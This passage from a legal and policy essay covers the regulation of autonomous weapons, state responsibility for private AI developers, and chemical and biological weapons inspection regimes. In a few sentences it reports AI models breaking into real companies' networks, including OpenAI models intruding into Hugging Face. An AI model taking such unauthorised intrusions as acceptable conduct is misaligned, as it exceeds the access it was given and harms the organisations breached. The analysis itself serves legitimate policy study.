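Russia could do this alone because the parties decide by consensus. According to a United Nations paper for the Second Review Conference in 2001, the parties had always deliberated and negotiated by consensus and had taken no decisions by vote. Under Article 8 of the Convention, however, a majority of the parties can bring about a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Seventy of the 128 parties, more than half, supported negotiations by September. But a protocol binds only the states that consent to it, so a majority could not impose one on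 the United States, Russia or Israel.

The number of states in favor depends on what is being proposed. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including the seventy parties, that were ready to move to negotiations. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) puts the number pressing for quick adoption of binding rules in November at nearly 100. In October, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) names the five that voted against it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Voting for a resolution requires little of a government, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how many would put effort into a treaty.

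Early on Saturday, 21 November, the parties to the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. They chose that word because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as the conference's Swiss president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

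Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the parties had missed an opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable. The expert group's previous mandate produced only elements of an instrument, so a mandate for a complete one is a step forward, but any party that dislikes the result in 2028 can still block it or insist that it remain voluntary.

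### Whether existing law is enough

The United States argued in a paper for the conference that a new treaty was unnecessary because the law of war already applied to autonomous weapons. According to the Bulgarian news article *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, which relays an account from Newsweek, the United States also argued that states can adopt and update voluntary rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create a separate set of rules for the countries that ratified it. It further argued that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are excessively harmful by nature, and that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the risk to civilians compared with weapons that lack them.

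Russia took a similar position in September. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and thought states should decide for themselves how to keep these weapons under human control. He also thought the weapons offered large advantages in applying the law of war.

Treaty supporters agree that the law of war applies but say its rules are too general. An attacker must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, but no existing rule specifies how well a commander has to understand a weapon that will choose its own targets. The ICRC stresses that such weapons can be unpredictable. One of its legal advisers, Georgia Haines, told the US broadcaster NPR that current systems do not understand context as people do and carry an incredibly high risk of misidentifying a target. Austria worries that without more specific rules, each country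 will develop its own interpretation of the law.

The United States weakened its argument about speed by proposing five years for its guidelines. Supporters of a treaty wanted to finish negotiating in one year, although ratification would have taken longer. The argument about separate rules applies to every treaty, and also to voluntary guidelines, since governments can ignore them.

The claim that autonomy could protect civilians deserves more attention, because a weapon that aims better may kill fewer bystanders, but the public evidence is too thin to settle it. Experts cited by the news agency DPA said in November that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, while activists cited by the Associated Press said that drones able to strike independently had already appeared in conflict zones in a few instances. Mother Jones cites a UN report finding that drone strikes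 caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. That figure combines semi-autonomous drones with others, so it cannot show whether autonomy increased or reduced the harm to civilians.

The claim that better targeting spares civilians assumes a user who wants to spare them. An army may have lawyers, training and a reason to care about its reputation, but a group that wants to terrorise a town has none of these, and better targeting may only help it kill more people. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit the weapons, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said that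 individuals could already buy or even build some of these weapons easily.

A treaty among states would not by itself stop an individual from building an autonomous weapon, but it could help if it gave governments a definite offence to write into national law. The ICRC's working paper for the September session proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and a rule that others may target only objects that are military by nature. Because the ban would cover weapons "designed" to target humans, a national law based on it could apply to a company before anyone fired the weapon. The consensus text contains no such ban, and the states that cut the references to design in September are unlikely to welcome one.

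### The gap between military and civilian rules

The weapons talks concern armed conflict. A 2001 amendment extended the CCW from wars between states to civil wars for the countries that accepted it, but the convention still excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. A gang killing a rival with a self-guided drone in a peaceful city would therefore be a matter for the police. The main civilian rules on AI, which might otherwise cover such cases, contain exceptions for military work.

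The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties directly on companies, including those outside Europe that supply the European market. Article 2(3) excludes systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation is involved, so the exclusion covers a private arms company's systems as well as a ministry's. Because the exclusion applies only to exclusive use, a company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies must still follow the Act for the civilian product.

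The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, has a broader exclusion. Article 3 excludes matters relating to national defence, and a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. The convention also regulates companies less directly. Each party must address the risks that private actors create, but may do so either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking other suitable measures.

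The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, assesses evidence but does not regulate. The Assembly limited its work to the non-military domain, so the panel can study the risks of a general-purpose model in civilian use but not how armies might use the same model to select targets.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, cover part of the military side. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a declaration on human responsibility, testing and chains of command, but the United States and China did not. The declaration is voluntary and does not require consensus, so willing governments could endorse it without the others, but it gives no one a way to hold a company to its terms.

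Neither the AI Act nor the CCW elements impose duties on a company for the design of targeting software it sells only to armed forces. The AI Act excludes such software, and the CCW elements address the army that uses it. The buyer's weapons review and the seller's export licence may still catch problems.

Home-made weapons fall into this gap for another reason. The AI Act mainly regulates suppliers and professional users of AI systems, so it does little to stop someone who assembles an armed drone in a garage. The CCW also does not apply outside an armed conflict. Criminal law does, but usually only after the police have found the drone or somebody has been hurt.

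General models with hacking abilities are better covered, at least in Europe, because the AI Act has special duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The CCW elements fit models with hacking abilities badly because the definition requires a combination of weapons and technological components that can engage a target, and a language model that breaks into a computer network would be an odd example.

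Neither set of rules covers the targeting model in the invented case, even if State A belongs to the European Union. The company offers the model to everybody, so the AI Act's military exclusion may not apply. But the Act also exempts most free and open-source systems unless they fall under its prohibitions, its transparency rules or its list of high-risk uses, and that list has no category for weapons. The model is too specialised to count as general-purpose. State A's regulator would probably have no power under the Act to stop the release, and the expert group's elements would not require State A to create such a power.

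## When a state answers for a private developer

Even without a treaty on AI weapons, State C could try to hold State A responsible under the general law of state responsibility, which applies to every state and every subject. It could argue that the company's act counts as State A's own (attribution) or that State A did not do enough to prevent the harm (lack of due diligence). Attribution nearly always fails when a company develops a product on its own account. Due diligence is more promising, but it depends on what State A knew and what it could have done.

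### The rules of attribution

The standard rules are in the International Law Commission's (2001) Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts regard their main rules on attribution as customary law, which binds states without a signature. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations, so a claimant has to prove both.

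Private conduct does not normally count as the state's. The Commission rejected making governments answer for everything their citizens and companies do, partly out of respect for people who act on their own account. It listed a limited number of exceptions in which a state does answer for private conduct.

Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, armies, courts and local authorities. If an army attacks a market with a privately designed drone, the attack is the state's act. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, reach the same conclusion for cyber weapons that choose their own targets, because Article 4 applies whether a person or a machine carried out the final step. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, traces the conduct to the commanders and officials who decided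 to deploy the system. Under Article 7, a state also answers for its organs when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

A state-owned company is not automatically an organ of the state. International law generally treats companies as separate from their shareholders, so Türkiye's ownership of STM, the maker of the Kargu-2, would not by itself make STM's design decisions Turkish state conduct. In 1987, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal refused to attribute to Iran a seizure of property by its national oil company, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to order the seizure.

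Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that national law empowers to exercise public authority. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when its officers make an arrest, but not when its clerks sell tickets. If a law authorised a security firm to disable hostile servers on the government's behalf, Article 5 would probably apply to that work. Training and selling a model, by contrast, are commercial activities. Anthropic was not using any public power when it chose which companies could try Claude Mythos Preview, however much the choice mattered to governments.

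Under Article 11, private conduct becomes a state's own if the state later "acknowledges and adopts" it. The usual example is the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice found that the militants had not acted for Iran when they stormed the embassy, although Iran had failed to protect it. The occupation became Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and ordered it to continue. Mere approval is not enough, so a minister who praised a patriotic hacker would not make the hack a state act. A government that took over the hacker's access and kept using it would come much closer to adopting the hack.

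### How much control is enough

Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the law. Most disputes concern control, and two international courts have set different tests for it.

In the 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to hold the United States responsible for the rebels' violations of the law of war. In 1986 the Court ruled that financing, training and equipping the contras, and even selecting targets and planning their campaign as a whole, did not make their violations American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. The United States was still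 responsible for its own officials' acts, including arming and training the rebels.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in its 1999 appeal judgment against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some of the charges applied only in an international conflict, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf. They held that "overall control" was enough. A state has overall control if it funds and equips a group and also helps plan and supervise the group's military operations, even if it doesn't control each attack.

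Suppose a government arms a militia with AI-guided drones and helps run its campaign, and the militia then bombs a hospital on its own initiative. The bombing is probably the government's act under the Tadić test, but not under the Nicaragua test unless the government controlled that operation.

The International Law Commission noted that the Tadić judges were dealing with individual guilt and with which law applied to the conflict, and it left the degree of control required to be decided on the facts of each case. Nayak and colleagues read the Commission as adopting the stricter test, effective control, but that goes slightly further than the Commission's wording. The International Court of Justice, which is the court most likely to hear a claim between states, applied effective control again in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Critics object that this test rewards governments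 for leaving the details to their proxies. Its defenders reply that a looser test would make governments answer for crimes they did not order and could not have stopped.

The choice of test matters much less for developers than for armed groups. The Tadić judges applied the overall control test only to organised groups with a military-style hierarchy. For private individuals, they required specific instructions from the state. A software company fits neither description well, but its government customers rarely plan and supervise its operations as Yugoslavia did with the Bosnian Serb forces.

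A state therefore does not usually become responsible for a developer's conduct by buying, funding or licensing its product. A ministry that orders a thousand drones has specified their range and price, but it has not directed the maker's sales to other buyers. A research grant creates a weaker link than the money and weapons that the contras received. A licence permits a company to act but does not instruct it to, and Article 5 does not cover firms that merely have permission under ordinary regulation. The state would be responsible if a ministry paid a company to hack a particular foreign hospital, because the company would be acting on the ministry's instructions.

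The purchase and the licence are still acts of officials, so the state answers for them if they break one of its own obligations. Boutin argues that a government buying military AI must test whether the system can comply with the law of war, must seek the information it needs from the supplier, and cannot use "wilful blindness" as an excuse.

The same rules apply to hacking, and *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a report from the Geneva security institute GCSP, explains how. A claimant has to identify the people responsible, and their link to a government, with reasonable certainty. Even insiders can find this difficult. OpenAI, for example, was slow to recognise its own models' intrusion into Hugging Face. Good evidence also does not guarantee a remedy. Nayak and colleagues examined eleven cyber operations that investigators had linked to states,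 and found fairly strong technical evidence but almost no compensation or legal consequences. They chose the cases themselves, but the sample includes NotPetya, a 2017 attack that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries.

### Due diligence, from warships to the climate

A state can also answer for its own failure to restrain a private party. In the best-known early case, Confederate agents ordered warships from private British yards during the American Civil War. The American minister in London warned the British government about one under construction near Liverpool and sent evidence, but officials hesitated over the law, and the ship sailed in July 1862 before they could detain it. It left without guns, which another vessel delivered off the Azores. Renamed *Alabama*, the ship captured or destroyed about 65 American ships.

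In 1871 Britain and the United States agreed to send the dispute to five arbitrators in Geneva. Their treaty required a neutral government to use "due diligence" to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from fitting out a ship that it had reasonable grounds to believe would attack a friendly country. In 1872 the arbitrators found that Britain had not used due diligence in the cases of the *Alabama* and two other cruisers, and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. They held that a government must take more care when the danger to the other country is greater. They also rejected gaps in British law as an excuse.

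The *Alabama* is an imperfect precedent for the targeting model, although its private builder also supplied something that became a weapon only after somebody else armed it. Britain accepted the rules for the arbitration but denied that they had been law in 1862. The rules also applied only to ships. British merchants could lawfully sell rifles to either side, and a 1907 convention confirmed that neutral states need not prevent private arms exports to countries at war. A company can also upload a model in an afternoon without knowing who will download it, whereas the *Alabama* took months to build in plain view and had a customer whom American agents could investigate.

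The International Court of Justice stated the duty more generally in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. Without deciding who had laid the mines, the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. As Boutin recalls, the judges recognised that every state has a duty not to "knowingly" let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Albania's control of its waters did not alone prove that it knew, but that control made direct evidence hard for Britain to obtain, so the judges were readier to rely on circumstantial evidence. The same approach could help a state whose investigators cannot enter a foreign AI laboratory.

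*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned a Finnish company's mill on the Uruguayan bank of a river shared with Argentina. The Court explained that due diligence requires a government to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly against public and private operators. It found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and consult Argentina through the proper channels, but that Argentina had failed to prove that Uruguay neglected its duty to prevent pollution.

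In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied due diligence to climate change in a non-binding advisory opinion. It said a state can be responsible if it fails to pass the laws needed to limit emissions by private companies under its jurisdiction. The state is responsible for its failure to regulate, and the companies' emissions are not treated as its own act. The standard is demanding because the danger is grave, but it varies with each country's means. The opinion concerns the environment, where states have made many specific promises, whereas they have made very few about AI.

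These cases suggest three conditions for holding a state responsible. The government must have known about the risk or been able to foresee it. It must have had the capacity to act, which includes legal powers, expertise and money. And it must have failed to take the measures that a reasonable government would have taken in its place. Because the duty concerns conduct, a government that made a proper effort is not responsible merely because the harm happened anyway.

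It is becoming easier to prove that a state knew about the risks of the largest AI models, since developers now publish accounts of break-ins by their own systems. A government that read OpenAI's account could hardly call a similar intrusion unforeseeable. Knowledge is harder to prove for small projects, because officials may never have heard of them. A victim may also have to wait for an attack before it can complain of weak rules, because under Article 14 of the 2001 Articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs.

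### Whether states must already regulate dangerous AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty to regulate dangerous AI, which would avoid that wait. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which governments should not postpone protection against serious or irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. The principle began in environmental law and spread to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Druzin and colleagues infer that it is now a general principle that covers any threat of this gravity, including the possibility of human extinction caused by AI.

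They then argue that precaution is a duty as well as a justification. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the UN's law of the sea tribunal treated precaution as part of due diligence wherever there were "plausible indications of potential risks". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, holds that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. It has also considered dangers from rising seas that were ten to fifteen years away. On this reasoning, a state that ignored credible warnings about AI would breach this duty before any disaster happened.

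The weakest step in Druzin and colleagues' argument is extending precaution from environmental law to all other fields. They themselves cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and a scholar who confines it to the environment. James Crawford, who led the final work on the 2001 Articles, described precaution as able to justify regulation, which is less than a duty to regulate. Druzin and colleagues would also require developers to prove their products safe before release, but in *Pulp Mills* the Court held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

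Opponents also object to the policy, arguing that AI brings large and fairly certain benefits while the danger of extinction is speculative, so governments should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that waiting may leave no chance to correct a mistake. They point out that Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a version of it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a reasonable answer for extinction, but it gives little guidance on which rules a government must adopt, and the usual wording of the principle calls only for "cost-effective" measures.

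For weapon-like AI, a claimant has a stronger case relying on ordinary foreseeability than on precaution, because models have already broken into real companies and armed groups already use drones. Boutin supports a similar duty with a more modest argument, that human rights law obliges states to regulate private developers within their jurisdiction where necessary, subject to a standard of reasonable diligence.

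Victims in another country would still struggle to bring a claim. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear claims by young people in Portugal against some thirty other countries over their emissions, because the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court takes a broader view of jurisdiction, but neither court has authority over the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based. China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the United States does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. A modest version of the existing duty to regulate is plausible, but these two governments have little reason to fear a ruling on it.

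### The Outer Space Treaty as a model

States have agreed to answer for private activity in outer space. During negotiations over the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow companies. Under the compromise in Article VI, companies may operate in space, but each state bears "international responsibility for national activities", whether its own agencies or private bodies carry them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. Many lawyers read Article VI as a special rule of attribution, under which a claimant need not show that the government instructed or controlled the company.

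Under a separate 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object, arranges its launch or provides the launch site must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. Governments now commonly pass the risk on to private operators by requiring licences and insurance.

Supervision does not always work. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket, although the US communications regulator had refused permission because they might be too small to track. The regulator later obtained a $900,000 settlement, which was possible because the satellites were in a known orbit and the company was under its jurisdiction.

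An equivalent of Article VI for AI would matter most before any harm occurred. A government that had to authorise powerful models would need to know who was training them, and could no longer claim not to know. If it also had to pay for damage, it would have good reason to demand tests and insurance from developers.

But copying Article VI alone would not settle who pays for an attack. Attribution makes the release of a model the state's act, but a claimant must still show that the release broke a rule. Since no general rule forbids publishing targeting software, the treaty would also need to restrict such releases or impose liability without fault. Boutin suggests that governments should debate such liability for military AI and acknowledges that it would require new law.

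Supervision would also be harder than in space. Rocket launches are few and visible, whereas anybody can publish an AI model, and nobody can supervise copies that strangers have downloaded. A company may be registered in one country, train its model in a second and serve customers in a hundred more, so states would have to agree which of them was the "appropriate" one. This approach would work much better for the few companies that train the largest systems than for hobbyists. Governments would also take on a heavier burden than they did with Article VI in 1967, when there was hardly any private space industry to answer for.

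### Which state answers for the attack on the town

The table applies these rules to the invented case.

| Rule | State A (company) | State B (person who adapts the model) | State C (attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution under Articles 4, 5, 8 and 11 | Does not answer | Does not answer | Does not answer for the group |
| Due diligence towards other states | Answers for its own inaction if it could foresee and reasonably limit the misuse | Answers if officials knew or should have known and did nothing | Owes no duty here, because the harm is at home |
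| Right to life | May answer for weak regulation, but its duty to victims abroad is uncertain | Same as State A | Answers if it neglected reasonable protection for the town |
| A treaty modelled on Article VI | Answers for failing to authorise or supervise the release | May answer for the adaptation | Answers only for developers of its own |

No state is responsible for the killings themselves. State C cannot rely on Article 16 of the 2001 Articles either, because it makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state break the law, and the armed group is not a state.

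State C's best claim is that State A failed to exercise due diligence, but the strength of that claim depends on facts not given in the case. If the company was small and nobody had warned the authorities, the claim would probably fail. It would be much stronger if State A's intelligence service knew that armed groups were looking for such software, and the government had the power to stop the release but did nothing. A second attack would also be easier to foresee than the first, and by then State A could at least order the company to stop distributing the model.

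Even a successful claim might bring no money. In the 2007 genocide case, the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed to try to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, but awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that a proper effort would have prevented it. State A could similarly argue that the group would have found another model. Causation was easier for the United States to prove in 1872, because a warship held in port could not have sunk any ships.

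The claim against State B is weaker because the police are unlikely to notice a person adapting software at home. The claim would be stronger if he had been openly supplying the group and the authorities had tolerated it.

Under Article 10, the conduct of a rebel movement that becomes the government counts as the conduct of the state. If the rebels won, State C would therefore be responsible for the attack on its own town, and its new rulers would be badly placed to complain that State A failed to stop them from getting the software.

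## How disarmament treaties reach private laboratories and factories

State C's claim against State A would depend on what a reasonable government should have done, which the two could dispute for years. For chemical weapons, states have answered much of that question in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its 193 parties to criminalize these weapons for everyone on their territory, report each year on their chemical industry and let international inspectors into private factories. A treaty between states can therefore reach far into ordinary business, but much of that reach depends on having something physical to inspect.

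### A definition based on purpose

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) is a chemical weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it, unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, farming or research, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore keep chlorine to treat water, even though chlorine counts as a chemical weapon when it is put in a bomb.

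The breadth of the Chemical Weapons Convention mattered in February 2026, when five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that is on none of the convention's lists. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, replied that it covers any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity, whether the chemical came from an animal or a laboratory (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

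### How a company comes under inspection

Inspections use three schedules that rank chemicals by the danger they pose and their usefulness to industry, plus a fourth category for plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. At the end of 2024, 5,072 sites in 80 countries were open to inspection (OPCW annual report, 2025).

| Category | Typical contents | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2025 | Minimum notice |
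|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX and ricin, with few peaceful uses | 28 | 11 | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2 | Precursors with limited commercial uses | 229 | 49 | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene and other bulk industrial chemicals | 374 | 10 | 120 hours |
| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals in large amounts | 4,441 | 130 | 120 hours |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a company deals mainly with its own government. British firms and universities send their figures to officials, who compile a national declaration for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. When the OPCW chooses a site to inspect, it notifies the government. In India, the notice goes to the National Authority for the CWC. Inspectors then compare the plant with its declaration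 and check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there.

National law makes these steps binding on companies. Australia's act (Australian Government, 1994), for example, requires permits and notifications and authorizes Australia's own inspectors to check compliance. A company that refuses to cooperate breaks Australian law, and Australia is accountable to the other parties to the treaty.

OPCW inspection coverage is good for the most dangerous chemicals and thin elsewhere. Inspectors visited 39% of Schedule 1 sites in 2024 but only 3% of the "other" plants, a rate of about one visit per plant every thirty years. They recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for unresolved questions about compliance, in the year's 200 industry inspections, although 11 inspections left issues that needed further attention. This is only modest evidence that private firms obey the rules, because somebody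 making a weapon would be unlikely to declare the plant, and inspectors took samples for analysis on just six visits.

The records are also patchy. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 states that met the 31 March 2026 deadline for reporting on 2025. Kuwait filed its report for 2024 almost twelve months late. Exporters' and importers' figures disagreed for 567 of the 807 large transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals declared for 2023. Most of these discrepancies probably have innocent causes, such as different ways of counting, but so many would make a small theft hard to notice.

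Before the pandemic, the OPCW conducted 241 industry inspections a year, compared with 200 in 2025. It planned 210 for 2026, but its head warned in March that rising costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing them. The Russian state news agency TASS reported in *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) that member states had failed to pay about a quarter of the year's budget by November, and that the OPCW's head had asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December.

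 Sabrina Dallafior, who gave that instruction, had taken over from the previous head only in July.

### Criminal laws and suspected cheating

Inspectors see only declared sites, so the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on criminal law to cover people and companies elsewhere. Article VII requires each state party to prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing anything the convention bans states from doing, and to extend its criminal law to its citizens abroad. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that Article VI also requires each state party to ensure that private actors develop, make, trade and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes.

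By July 2025, 166 of the 193 parties had reported passing such laws, and the laws of 130 covered every item on the OPCW's minimum list, which includes penalties and controls on toxic chemicals. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists the other 27 as either having no law or not having reported one. The number with complete laws rose slowly, from 118 in 2021 (OPCW, 2021). These counts rely on governments' own reports and do not show whether the laws are enforced.

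If one party suspects another of hiding something, it can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere in the suspected country. No party had requested one by the end of 2024, partly because a wrong accusation is embarrassing and invites retaliation. When allegations of chemical attacks arose in Sudan's civil war, the OPCW's head told members that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

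The arrangement relies on governments wanting to control their private parties. It offers much less protection against a government that is itself the offender. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accuses Russia of being one.

### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also defines weapons by purpose, and Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent their development within its territory. But it created no inspectorate and requires no declarations from industry. Under a later political agreement, parties are supposed to exchange some information each year, but many do not. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a vast secret weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian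 drug developer.

Negotiators spent more than six years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In March 2001 their Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise under which governments would declare certain laboratories and vaccine plants, and a small international staff would visit some of them and investigate suspected violations. That July the American delegate, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not accept the text even with amendments. The United States argued that the visits would be too weak to expose a determined cheat, yet intrusive enough to reveal the secrets of honest drug companies and biodefence laboratories. In December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year.

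American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits under the biological protocol. They feared that even a brief visit could reveal valuable secrets, such as a microbial strain or the settings of a fermenter. Chemical companies had similar fears in the 1980s, but their American trade association hosted trial inspections, helped shape the rules and urged the Senate to approve the chemical treaty in 1997. Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, because it restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined. The biological protocol offered drug companies no comparable benefit. It failed partly because of industry opposition, but the Bush administration also had its own military objections, and other governments disagreed about export controls.

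Biological facilities are also harder to inspect. A fermenter can produce a vaccine one month and a weapon the next, and a few cells can grow into a large stock, so inspectors learn little from measuring what a laboratory holds.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 2022 its parties set up a working group to strengthen it, including through verification. In December 2024 the group failed to agree even on new bodies for scientific advice and assistance, because a single objection can block a decision. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argued in CBW Magazine (2025) that improvement was unlikely in the near term and would eventually require declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did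 not explain how it would work. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

A treaty does not bind countries that have not joined it, and private suppliers can operate from those countries. In October 2003, officials diverted the ship *BBC China* to an Italian port and found parts for uranium centrifuges bound for Libya. A Malaysian engineering company had made the parts, and said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. The order came from a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had also supplied Iran and North Korea through workshops and trading firms in several countries. Khan had long headed a state laboratory, so he was not purely a private dealer, but Pakistan's government denied authorising the sales. He confessed on television in February 2004 and received a pardon the next day.

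The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 that April. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every member state, so no government had to ratify anything. The resolution imposes three main duties:

- States must not support non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- States must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use these weapons and their means of delivery, or to help or finance anyone who does.
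- States must account for and protect related materials, police their borders, and control exports, transit and the money behind them.

A "non-state actor" is any person or body acting without a state's lawful authority, so the term covers companies as well as terrorists. Several governments complained that the Security Council's fifteen members were writing laws for the whole world. The Council replied, in effect, that one country with weak laws could supply other countries' enemies.

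Most states have complied only in part. More than 180 have sent the Council's 1540 committee at least one report, but the committee depends largely on information from governments and cannot impose penalties. The OPCW's figures provide a rough check on compliance. Every state has had to outlaw private chemical weapons since 2004, but 27 parties to the chemical treaty had still not reported an implementing law by 2025. Many of the remaining gaps reflect a shortage of lawyers, customs officers and laboratories, so much of the work is now training. The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) describes workshops on legislation, border controls and chemical security held with the committee's experts.

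### Would the chemical treaty have stopped Aum Shinrikyo?

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is a useful test case for these rules because it made a nerve agent without any government's help. It recruited trained chemists, bought ingredients through front companies and built a plant near Mount Fuji to produce about 70 tonnes of sarin. The plant never worked properly, but the group made smaller batches and used sarin to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. In March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. At the time, Japan had signed but not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was not yet in force.

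Declarations would probably not have exposed Aum. Its starting material, phosphorus trichloride, is now on Schedule 3, which requires declarations from large producers, importers and exporters but not from domestic buyers. Some of the later ingredients are on Schedule 2, and a plant that makes more than a tonne of them a year has to report it, but Aum would have had to report itself. An undeclared plant would not have been on the inspectors' list, and a challenge inspection would have required another government to accuse Japan.

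A criminal law against making sarin might have helped the police prevent the subway attack. By late 1994 they had found traces of sarin by-products in soil near Aum's compound and had begun to follow the group's purchases, but making sarin was not in itself a crime in Japan. If it had been, the police would have had grounds for a search months before the attack. After a newspaper reported the soil finding on 1 January 1995, Aum hurriedly destroyed most of its stock and disguised the plant. Japan passed a law against making sarin within weeks of the attack.

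A national law may not be enough to stop a private group. Japan outlawed biological weapons in 1982, yet Aum Shinrikyo grew anthrax bacteria and sprayed them from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 without being caught. Neighbours complained about the smell, but the police were wary of investigating a registered religion. Nobody fell ill, apparently because the group had used a harmless vaccine strain. A law helps only if officials look for violations, and suppliers who report odd orders are often better placed than an inspector in The Hague to notice a small group.

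### What inspectors could see of AI

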